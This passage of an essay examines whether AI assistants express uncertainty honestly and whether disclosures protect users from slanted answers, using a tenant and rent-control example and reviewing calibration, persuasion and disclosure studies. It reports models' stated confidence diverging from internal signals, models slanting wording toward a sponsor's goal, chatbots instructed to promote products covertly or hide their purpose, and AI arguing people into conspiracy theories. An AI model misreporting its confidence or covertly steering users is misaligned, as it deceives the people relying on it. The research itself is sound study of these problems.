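One task asked models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to estimate the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers could calculate the true probability from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models put their chance of being right at 34 percent on average, but the true chance was under 10 percent. Across all versions of the task, the models sold as "reasoning" models were well calibrated on average, while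 the ordinary chat models were about 14 percentage points too confident.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 four-option questions. Someone who picked answers at random and always said "25%" would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did much better, at 0.103, but five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was among the newest. One volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

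A more recent model was badly overconfident on a much harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving. After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54, but it solved 9. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for estimating 50 percent on every problem.

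The design makes the model look worse than it would on problems someone else chose, because a list of problems a model expects to solve will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated. Its estimates were still useful for comparing problems. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

Whether rent control will reduce construction in a particular city is closer to these hard questions than to trivia. It also doesn't come with multiple-choice answers, and *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that even the larger models of the time were systematically overconfident on open-ended questions.

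### From the model to the user

A model may contain good information about its own reliability and still fail to express it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one pattern of activity inside models that tracked whether their answers were correct and another, almost unrelated, that tracked the confidence they stated. When the researchers adjusted the stated confidence to match the accuracy signal, the calibration error fell substantially. So some overconfidence is a failure of reporting, which a developer could fix without teaching the model anything new about the world.

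A model's statements about uncertainty can also depend on who is asking. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. A tenant frightened of eviction might therefore hear less about the odds than a calm landlord.

Users then have to interpret the words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers to multiple-choice questions.

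People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer about 75 to 78 percent of the time, while people's confidence was higher for it only 59 to 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at spotting mistakes. People trusted answers that began "I am sure" most, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". To estimate the effect of always matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the two matched. For those responses, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy.

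But on the multiple-choice questions, where people also had to choose an answer, wording that better matched the model's confidence did not help them choose correctly. Most lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, and in 82 percent of cases they chose its answer. An uncertain answer is most useful to someone who can check another source. If the assistant tells the tenant that it isn't sure whether her city's rent rules cover new buildings, she can read the rules.

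A confidence label had much less effect in a larger experiment. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. On a five-point scale, people gave answers marked as high-confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an AI system's high certainty also raised people's confidence in their own decisions by only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

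The results may differ because each of Warren and colleagues' participants saw a single answer, while those in the earlier study saw 40 with varying levels of confidence and could compare them. People may also not know what a label means. In interviews with eight users, some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

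Badly placed hedges can lead people to reject correct answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI partner's answers. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the answers that were wrong, acceptance of those answers fell from 59 to 34 percent, and acceptance of correct answers barely changed. When the system chose where to hedge, about three in ten of its hedges fell on correct answers, and acceptance of those answers fell from 87 to 49 percent. The comparisons for the system's own hedges weren't statistically significant, so this result is only suggestive. It fits the worry that a designer who adds caveats everywhere will teach people to doubt good answers along with bad ones.

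### Calibrated on every claim

Suppose an assistant could make twenty claims about rent control, ten that help the tenants' case and ten that help the landlords'. It is 80 percent sure of each, and eight in each group are true. If landlords fund its designer, the assistant could present the ten claims that help them and omit the other ten. Its calibration would be perfect and its Brier score would be 0.16, the same as if it had presented only the tenants' ten. Calibration tests score only the claims an assistant makes, so they don't penalize it for the claims it leaves out.

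If $s$ records whether the assistant chose to make a claim, its claims stay calibrated as long as

$$P(y = 1 \mid p = t,\, s = 1) = P(y = 1 \mid p = t).$$

This holds whenever the designer chooses claims by which side they help rather than by whether they are true. The tenant could weigh each claim correctly and still be misled, like the people in Batista and Griffiths' experiment who saw only examples that fit their guess.

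A designer doesn't need to leave anything out to steer people. *JANUS* tested 12 models on 160 scenarios, such as a bank describing a financial product. Each scenario included three favourable facts and three unfavourable ones, all stipulated to be true. Each model summarised each scenario twice, once under neutral instructions and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more customers.

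The models included about 99 percent of the facts whether or not they had a goal. But with a goal, they put favourable facts before unfavourable ones more often, by about 11 percentage points on average. Every model also shifted its wording toward the goal, by an amount equivalent to one fact in five changing from neutral to favourable. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". A small AI model judged the wording, though the researchers checked a sample of its judgements by hand. Most models showed almost no distortion in legal scenarios, so models can evidently present facts more neutrally in some settings.

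The wording of a probability can also steer people. "There is an 80 percent chance that you'll be able to stay" and "there is a 20 percent chance that you'll have to move" are equally well calibrated, but the second may worry the tenant more. *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines* suggests that assistants describe outcomes as both gains and losses, and give a range when a single number could anchor the user's judgement.

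Another partial remedy is to score the assistant on the question the user cares about. If an assistant's best estimate is that rent control has a 60 percent chance of letting a tenant stay for five years, but it tells her 30 percent, its expected Brier score rises by $0.3^2 = 0.09$. It can't avoid this penalty by choosing its supporting facts selectively. However, the outcome won't be known for five years, and the designer can still influence which question gets asked. An honest forecast of how many flats builders will put up could draw the tenant's attention away from whether she can keep hers.

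### Doubts about one side only

An assistant can also make one side look weaker by hedging that side's claims more. Suppose landlords and tenants make the same number of claims, and 80% of each side's claims are true, but the assistant states the landlords' claims with 95% confidence and the tenants' with 65%. Its average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%, so comparing the averages doesn't expose the bias. Expected calibration error would, because the assistant's confidence is off by 15 points in each group.

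Even that measure can miss a slant. Suppose the assistant states all twenty claims with 80% confidence, and seven of the landlords' ten are true but nine of the tenants' ten are. The assistant is perfectly calibrated overall because sixteen of the twenty are true, but it has overstated the landlords' case and understated the tenants'. A test that counts caveats would also miss this, because the assistant hedged both sides equally.

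An auditor can catch this by measuring calibration separately for each side. This would also help show whether extra caveats on one side were justified. The auditor would need many claims whose truth is already known, and a way to turn phrases such as "some studies suggest" into numbers. Turning phrases into numbers is difficult because people read them differently.

### When there is no outcome to check

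"Should the city adopt rent control?" is partly a question of values, so it has no outcome $y$ to use in the Brier score. An assistant could express uncertainty about the question in several ways.

An AI system could report the spread of opinion, for example that 60 percent of residents support rent control. That is a factual claim that a survey could show to be wrong. But the designer has to decide whose opinions to report. A poll of the city's residents leaves out people who couldn't afford to move there, and a poll of homeowners would probably give a different answer from a poll of tenants. The designer also has to decide how much popularity should count.

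Reporting expert disagreement is safer for predictions about construction, where economists have relevant knowledge. But their training gives them no special authority on who should bear the cost of housing. Economists, housing lawyers and moral philosophers may each show a different level of disagreement, so a designer could report the profession that helps its side. Even a large majority is weaker evidence if the experts all learned their view from the same few teachers.

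The assistant could instead state its own moral uncertainty: "I am 70% confident that a city owes more to its present tenants than to newcomers." Philosophers sometimes assign probabilities to moral claims, and such a number might describe an honest person's state of mind well. But no event will show that it should have been 30%. An auditor can check that the assistant gives the landlord and the tenant the same number, and that its confidence in a claim and its confidence in the claim's denial add up to 100%, but a designer could pass both checks with whatever number it preferred.

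The percentages an assistant gives for moral claims could also mislead people because its percentages for factual claims are reliable. If the tenant has learned that the assistant's 70% claims about housing turn out to be true about 70% of the time, she may give the same weight to its 70% for a claim about what a city owes her, although nobody has tested that figure.

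## Does telling users about an AI system's slant protect them?

If the tenant knew that landlords funded her assistant, she might look for the accurate claims it had left out. Disclosure also requires less of a designer than neutrality, because the designer can keep the slant as long as users know about it.

A designer could disclose at least five things, each useful to her in a different way.

| What the designer discloses | What the tenant could do with it |
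|---|---|
| She is talking to an AI system | Stop assuming that the speaker has ever rented a flat, and check claims she might have accepted from a person |
| The system has a known slant | Ask for the other side's best case, or discount what she reads |
| Somebody pays for a recommendation | Compare it with options that nobody paid to promote |
| The system's instructions | See which conclusion it is arguing for, and by what method |
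| How the designer tested it, and the results | Choose another assistant before she asks anything |

### Knowing that it's an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model wrote the message, another was told that a human policy expert wrote it, and a third saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The increase differed by about a tenth of a point between the AI-label and no-label groups, with a margin of error of roughly two points.

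Only 31 percent of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the label was news to most of those who saw it. This result therefore can't be explained by people ignoring a label because they had already guessed what it said. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the messages persuaded people with facts and logic, which seem credible whoever the author is. The label also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust.

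In a live conversation, people usually already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Participants knew it was arguing on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, and by 13.1 points with an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner during it. The researchers could rule out that the label changed this by more than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone in both groups knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

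Some earlier experiments found that AI labels matter. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the arguments were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. This is compatible with the newer results, since an argument can change people's minds even if they rate it as weak.

Labels don't seem to affect learning either. In Karell, Shu and colleagues' *Generating the Past* (2025), people who read GPT-4o's summaries of the Seattle strike and the 1968 student protests remembered more facts than people who read Wikipedia's, whether or not they knew that an AI had written the summaries. The experiment measured recall, not opinions, so we can't tell from it whether a label would have prevented the small liberal shift that Shu and colleagues found with summaries of the same events. Remembering more also doesn't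 mean that a summary was neutral, because readers of deliberately slanted AI summaries also remembered more than Wikipedia's readers.

### Naming the slant

A warning that names a political direction has more effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on at least one of six topics. They counted the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing as a misconception, for example. Each participant then exchanged three messages with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

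Before the chat, some Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and some Democrats read that it leaned right. A stronger version of the message added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

| Warning before the chat | Average move toward the economists' view, on a 0–4 scale |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 |
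| The same, plus Altman's political ties | 0.86 |

The stronger warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28 percent, and the milder one by 23 percent. Both reduced it significantly more than a general notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, quotes the notice, which advised people to treat the answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth" but also mentioned developers' efforts to reduce bias. The notice didn't indicate which way readers should correct for bias, and it may have reassured them.

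This isn't clear evidence of protection, though, because the chatbot was arguing for the expert consensus. If the economists are right about rent control, the warning left people further from the truth. The researchers also gave opposite warnings about the same chatbot, both based on true facts. They told participants from one party about Altman's donations to Democrats, and participants from the other about his gift to President Trump's inaugural fund. A warning can steer people through the facts it includes, just as an answer can. A politician who dislikes an assistant's accurate answers could use a warning to discredit them.

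Warnings had no detectable effect on people writing with an AI system. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, and her colleagues. They built a word processor that suggested how to continue an essay, and gave the suggestions a hidden slant. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, those who got suggestions favouring the tests ended up nearly half a point more supportive than those who wrote alone. The suggestions changed people's views more than a list of the same arguments did, and the shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who never accepted a suggestion.

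The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, and this time they told some of them about the AI's bias, either before they wrote or just afterwards. Telling them at either point did not reduce the shift in their opinions.

One possible reason is that a person talking to a chatbot can argue with it. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read the stronger warning wrote more and pushed back more. Someone writing her own essay has no one to argue with, and may have trouble telling which of her thoughts began as a suggestion. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each slanted suggestion to work.

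### Naming the sponsor

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested warnings of this kind with about 2,000 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

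| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

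Promotion raised the share from about 20 percent to 61.2 percent, and the warning and labels lowered it by only 5.7 points, about a seventh of that increase. The reduction was not statistically significant, although a true reduction of up to about 12 points is within the margin of error. Even with the labels, people were bad at identifying which books the chatbot had favoured. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many of them didn't connect "sponsored" with "biased".

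Someone who likes the sound of a free, sponsored e-book loses little by taking it. People might take more notice of a label on a mortgage. But the last two rows of the table cast doubt on relying on labels, because more people took the promoted books from the chatbot that labeled them than from the one that hid its promotion. A company that must label its advertisements may find that it can promote products more aggressively and still benefit.

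### Showing the instructions

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a third group saw the same AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions. The card with these instructions showed which position the chatbot would argue for, that it would persuade with facts and evidence, and that it was supposed to conceal this goal. The chatbot behaved the same way in all three groups. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in the third group, about half as much as in the other two.

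The estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 policies. People who saw a label argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative than those who didn't, but they were hardly angry and wrote slightly more messages. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it.

This is the best result for disclosure in any of these experiments. Participants already knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, so knowing the sponsor's general purpose was evidently not enough. They learned from the card which conclusion to expect, which method to watch for, and that the chatbot was hiding something. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three pieces of information. Learning about the concealment may explain much of the effect, and few companies would instruct a chatbot to hide something if they had to publish the instruction.

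The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had previously persuaded people, and they showed each participant the card once. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that people who saw a card every day might stop reading it.

### How far should she correct?

Suppose an impartial answer would leave the tenant 60 percent sure that rent control reduces construction, and the landlord-funded assistant leaves her 75 percent sure. If a label tells her that the assistant favours landlords, she knows that she should lower her estimate, but not by how much. Let $b$ be the size of the slant and $c$ her correction. Her remaining error is $|b - c|$, and this is an improvement only if

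$$0 < c < 2b.$$

Here $b$ is 15 points. If she corrects by 10, she is off by 5 points instead of 15. If she distrusts the assistant so much that she corrects by 40, she ends up at 35 percent, further from the impartial answer than if nobody had warned her.

How much a warning reduces persuasion doesn't show whether it helped. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions changed their opinions by 6 points instead of 13. Seeing the instructions brought them closer to the right view if the evidence they heard justified a change of 3 points, but took them further from it if the evidence justified 12. None of the experiments compared participants' final opinions with those of people who had talked to an impartial assistant.

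Even a well-informed reader has trouble finding the slant in a single answer. A slanted assistant might open an article with construction costs, but so might an impartial one, since every article has to open with something. A reader also can't correct for the omission of a study she has never heard of. These difficulties may explain why the people who noticed the slant in Fisher and colleagues' partisan chatbots were influenced as much as those who didn't.

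For this reason, a disclosure that prompts the tenant to get more information is more useful than one that only makes her suspicious. For example, "This assistant works for a landlords' association. Ask the tenants' union for its case" would give her a way to check its claims. The experiments measured what people believed after one conversation, so they did not measure any benefit from what people looked up later.

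### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets disclosure duties that have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide chatbots must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 50 Transparency Obligations for Providers and Deployers of Certain AI Systems* states that it must be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

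Other parts of the article cover different problems:

- AI-generated content must carry a marking that software can detect. A provisional agreement of May 2026 gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026).
- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions, or to sort people by biometric data, must tell the people affected.
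- Publishers must label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it or has editorial control.

The Commission approved guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026. It has also proposed standard "AI-generated" icons, which Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes.

None of these duties covers slant. A landlords' association could run a chatbot that argues against rent control and comply with the chatbot rule by telling every user that it is an AI system, without saying who pays for the chatbot or what its instructions are. If the Commission considers it obvious that the chatbot is an AI, the association might not have to tell users even that. The required disclosure is the one that made no measurable difference in the experiment Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran in the week before the article took effect.

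Labels can still be worth having for other reasons. People have an interest in knowing whether a stranger who messages them is human, whether or not it affects their opinions. And a label on a fake photograph gives people information they often lack. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the EU's separate regulation on political advertising is a better model for protecting users from steering. It requires an advertisement to name its sponsor and, if the sponsor used personal data to target people, to explain how. They note that this regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots.

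### What developers publish

Some developers go beyond what Article 50 requires. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and Anthropic publishes its constitution for Claude, so anyone can read how the companies want their models to handle political questions. Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and after the South Africa incident in May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's.

A tenant could learn from these documents that her assistant is supposed to present both sides of a dispute about values. If it argues for one side unasked, she can tell that something has gone wrong. But she has to find and read them first, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a short card just before they started talking. The documents also have another limit, which is that a rule describes what the developer wants the model to do, and the model may not do it.

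Businesses that build products on someone else's model usually keep their system prompts private, and developers rarely release the reward models that shaped an assistant's habits or a full account of the text it learned from. Even a published prompt may not include all the instructions. Grok's prompt was public in July 2025, when xAI blamed the chatbot's antisemitic posts on old instructions that had been restored. Camargo's proof about hidden layers means that nobody can confirm from the answers alone that the published instructions are complete.

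Karell says in Yale University's release that Wikipedia is open about how people edit its entries, while chatbot development is opaque. Someone who suspects that Wikipedia's article on rent control is slanted can look up who added a sentence and what it replaced. An assistant's answer has no such history, because a sentence in it may reflect thousands of documents and the tastes of many raters.

Companies also publish their own test results, which could help a person choose an assistant. But the tenant can't tell from an average score for even-handedness whether rent control is one of the subjects the model handles badly.

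### Readers who can compare answers

The best defence of disclosure is that people such as auditors and journalists, rather than individual users, are the right ones to act on it. They can find a slant that a user has no chance of seeing. Similarly, few people read the accounts of the companies whose shares they own, but they benefit because analysts do.

Suppose an impartial assistant puts the landlords' argument first in half its answers about rent control, and a slanted one does so in 60 percent. The tenant thinks her assistant is equally likely to be either, and its answer begins with the landlords' argument. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it's slanted rises only to

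$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.5} \approx 55\%.$$

An auditor who collects 1,000 answers from each assistant would expect about 600 to favor one side if the assistant is slanted and about 500 if it is impartial. Chance would usually account for a difference of only 15 or 20, so the auditor can be almost certain which assistant is slanted. Researchers already work on this scale. *IssueBench* (2025) combines thousands of writing requests with hundreds of political issues to produce about 2.5 million prompts, which anyone can use to test a model for slant.

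Auditors can measure slant in a model's answers without the company's help, but they need disclosure to find out where the slant comes from and whether the company has broken its own rules. With a published system prompt, they can run a model with and without an instruction and see what changes, as Phan and colleagues did with Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness. Competitors have a commercial reason to run the same test and advertise the result. US agencies can already ask sellers about system prompts under federal purchasing rules, but the answers go to the agency, not the public.

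Disclosure might also change what designers do. If a landlords' association had to publish an instruction to hide its purpose, it might not give the instruction, which would protect even tenants who never read a disclosure. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment wanted stronger penalties for the campaign, which suggests that designers could face a backlash for being open. The experiment didn't test whether this would change how campaigns behave.

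Disclosure can protect users only if it is true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a company could misreport its purpose, and they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An inspector would need access to the running system, since a published prompt proves little by itself. Disclosure also works better for instructions than for latent bias, because a company can't disclose a slant it hasn't found.

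Competition might not reward the fairest assistant, either. Rathje and colleagues found that users preferred agreeable chatbots, so an audit that exposed an assistant's slant might drive away only the users who disagreed with that slant. Auditors also have the least access to the conversations where a designer's influence could be greatest. They can invent a tenant and give her a political identity, as Timoneda did, but they can't easily reproduce what an assistant has stored about a real tenant after a year of daily use. The developer can examine those conversations, within its privacy rules, but outsiders would have to take its word for what it found.

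## Can a dialogue be designed to test the user's view without pushing another?

A warning gives the tenant a reason to doubt what her assistant tells her about rent control, but she still has to find the other side's evidence herself. A designer could have the assistant help with this. It might answer a broader question than she asked, argue against her, ask why she believes what she does, or bring in another system or person. Any of these could change her mind, and it matters whether the change would come from the evidence or from what the designer wanted.

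### How people question a chatbot

People's questions to chatbots are more one-sided than their search engine queries. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research a controversial topic, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine and others a chatbot, and both tools drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. The researchers measured how far people's queries favoured their existing opinion, and chatbot users scored 15 to 16 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for search users.

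One likely reason is that people write to a chatbot as they would talk to a person, so they put more of their opinion into the question. One participant opened a question about student debt by complaining that American colleges are overpriced and greedy.

The one-sided questions did limited harm here, perhaps because the documents were balanced. The chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided than the search users', and on average people's stated opinions didn't shift noticeably toward the side they already favoured. But when everyone then read two new articles, one for their side and one against, chatbot users' agreement with the two differed about twice as much as search users' did.

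In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave people chatbots that leaned toward or against their existing view. People's score for one-sided questioning was 16 percent with a neutral chatbot and rose to 43 percent with one that supported their view. With an opposing chatbot it was 12 percent, hardly different from the neutral score. The opposing chatbot seemed to make people's essays more balanced, though that difference was only borderline significant. Participants could tell that the opposing chatbot leaned against their view, but they rated the supportive one as barely more biased than the neutral one.

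These results come from a 2023 model and short sessions. The researchers also reused the neutral group from the first experiment, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the slanted chatbots. Still, a designer who wants the tenant to see the landlords' evidence probably can't rely on her to ask for it, even if the assistant disagrees with her.

### Answering a broader question

The assistant could broaden the user's question. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. People's search terms leaned slightly toward what they already believed, even on subjects as mild as caffeine. When people looked up a food whose health effects they were unsure about, only 8 percent said they had chosen their words to confirm a belief. Most of the bias therefore seems accidental, which makes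 it easier to fix.

An answer can steer people even if it makes a token mention of the other side. In one study, people read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The answers acknowledged the opposing view, but the two groups still ended up with different opinions.

Asking people to correct for their own wording helped only partly, and doing a second search made no difference. In another study, Leung and Urminsky assigned people to look up either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, which left the two groups 1.67 points apart on a seven-point scale. The gap shrank to 0.87 points when people first had to consider what the opposite search might have led them to believe.

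So the researchers changed the answers instead. They had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version of the chatbot was meant to give the most relevant and accurate answer, while the other was told to cover pros, cons and several perspectives in the same number of words. People who got the broad answers thought better of older people's abilities (3.98 compared with 3.40) and found the answers just as useful and relevant. That should reassure designers who fear users will resent hearing more than they asked for.

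The Tulane study doesn't show that the broad answers were better. They moved people in one direction on average, and nobody measured whether that direction was right. An instruction to list pros and cons can also create false balance. Leung says in Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias* that the team still needs to learn when broader results would expose people to more inaccurate content.

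Another of the studies gives better evidence that broadening tests a view. Some participants researched caffeine with their own search terms, and others had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". People's earlier opinions predicted their later ones less strongly in the second group (a coefficient of 0.55 instead of 0.64). The reduction is modest, but a real test of people's views should make their conclusions depend less on where they started.

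### Arguing against the user

A more forceful design presents the strongest case against the user's view. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 then argued against those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop persisted two months later. Many psychologists had expected facts to have almost no effect because they thought people believed conspiracy theories for reasons unrelated to evidence.

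This is the best case for deliberately moving people toward a conclusion, because the evidence clearly supports the conclusion. What produced the effect matters, since people might have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, or given in after a long argument. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. Their first experiment included these versions:

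| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants thought of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI tried to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker. In it, the AI still said the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and sympathy for the people affected by the events. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, the full dialogue reduced belief by 14.6 points, a single tailored message by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated subject by 1.4. Nearly a quarter of the people who had leaned toward believing their theory leaned against it after the full dialogue.

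The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so some of the other features may matter too. For example, it doesn't rule out that the AI's effect was half as large among people who knew its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a drop of that size when they showed people a campaign chatbot's instructions. The version without facts also lacked several things at once, including sources and precise claims, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

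In the second row of the table, the AI did as well when it only set out to inform, as long as it supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. This is the most useful result for a designer who wants to avoid pushing, because it suggests that an assistant can correct the tenant's mistake about her city's rent rules without trying to win her over.

But the power of facts doesn't guarantee that people move toward the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could also talk people into conspiracy theories. An honest designer and a dishonest one can therefore use much the same method. Telling the model to provide only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for them. Later corrections also reversed the damage. Even under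 a rule about accuracy, though, a designer could still choose which accurate claims to include.

Rent control is also a harder subject than these conspiracy theories because it involves values as well as facts. If the tenant believes that rent control increases construction, and most studies find the opposite, an assistant can treat her belief in much the same way. But if she believes that the city owes more to its current tenants than to newcomers, arguing against her would be closer to campaigning.

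### Asking before answering

A gentler design starts by asking the user why she holds her view and what would change her mind. This is meant to help people discover gaps in their reasoning by having them explain it.

*Just the Facts* happens to include a rough test of whether explaining a belief weakens it. Most participants rated their belief after explaining their evidence for it, but one group rated it before. That group's average was 82.5, compared with 80.5 for people in the original version, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups also rated slightly different statements. Explaining a belief therefore seems to weaken it a little at most, and much less than the counterevidence did.

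The questions may still have helped, because the AI's reply addressed each participant's own reasons. If the tenant supports rent control because it kept her neighbours in their homes, she may learn little from an answer about construction.

Psychologists Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel tested a chatbot that combined questions with disagreement, in two experiments with 1,035 American adults. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, the chatbot challenged people's positions on subjects such as gun regulation and Ukraine. One version was blunt, a second hedged and acknowledged the person's view, and a third did the same but also paraphrased what the person said and asked questions. People who talked to the third version became less extreme, less hostile to their opponents, and more willing to discuss the subject with someone who disagreed.

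The experiments combined the questions with the paraphrasing and the softer wording, so they can't show how much the questions contributed. A less extreme view also isn't necessarily more accurate. Costello and colleagues found no link between an AI's efforts to build rapport and how much people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell. Their finding and the experiments' results could both be right if a considerate manner mainly affects how people feel about their opponents, while facts affect what they think happened.

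Someone can also ask questions to find out where to aim an argument. Gadamer's police interrogator asks many questions without being open to the answers.

### Two models, or several

A designer could have one model argue for rent control and another against it, and let the tenant judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Two models that could read it defended opposite answers and quoted passages in support. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help.

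That is an impressive gain, but every question had a right answer, and the judges could rely on the quotations being genuine. On rent control, the tenant would have no such assurance unless somebody checked the studies each side cited. A debate between two models also presents only two positions, so if they speak for current tenants and landlords, nobody represents people who want to move to the city. The same developer may also have built both models, and it could make one argue less well without anyone noticing.

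Consulting assistants from different developers would make that harder. Timoneda's six models treated users quite differently on abortion, so someone who tried two or three of them could well have noticed that the answer depended on the system. On other subjects, the models would all have made the same choices.

How much protection several assistants give depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Imagine that each of three assistants has a 20 percent chance of missing an important study. If their misses are independent, all three miss it only $0.2^3$, or 0.8 percent, of the time. But suppose that 10 percent of the time the study is absent from the web text that all three learned from, and that otherwise each misses it independently one time in nine. Each assistant still misses the study 20 percent of the time overall, but the chance that they all miss it is

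$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 10\%.$$

Adding ten more assistants would barely reduce this, because they would all lack the same study. Their agreement would also make the tenant more confident that nothing was missing.

### Mediating between people

An AI system can also help people test their views against each other's. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024).

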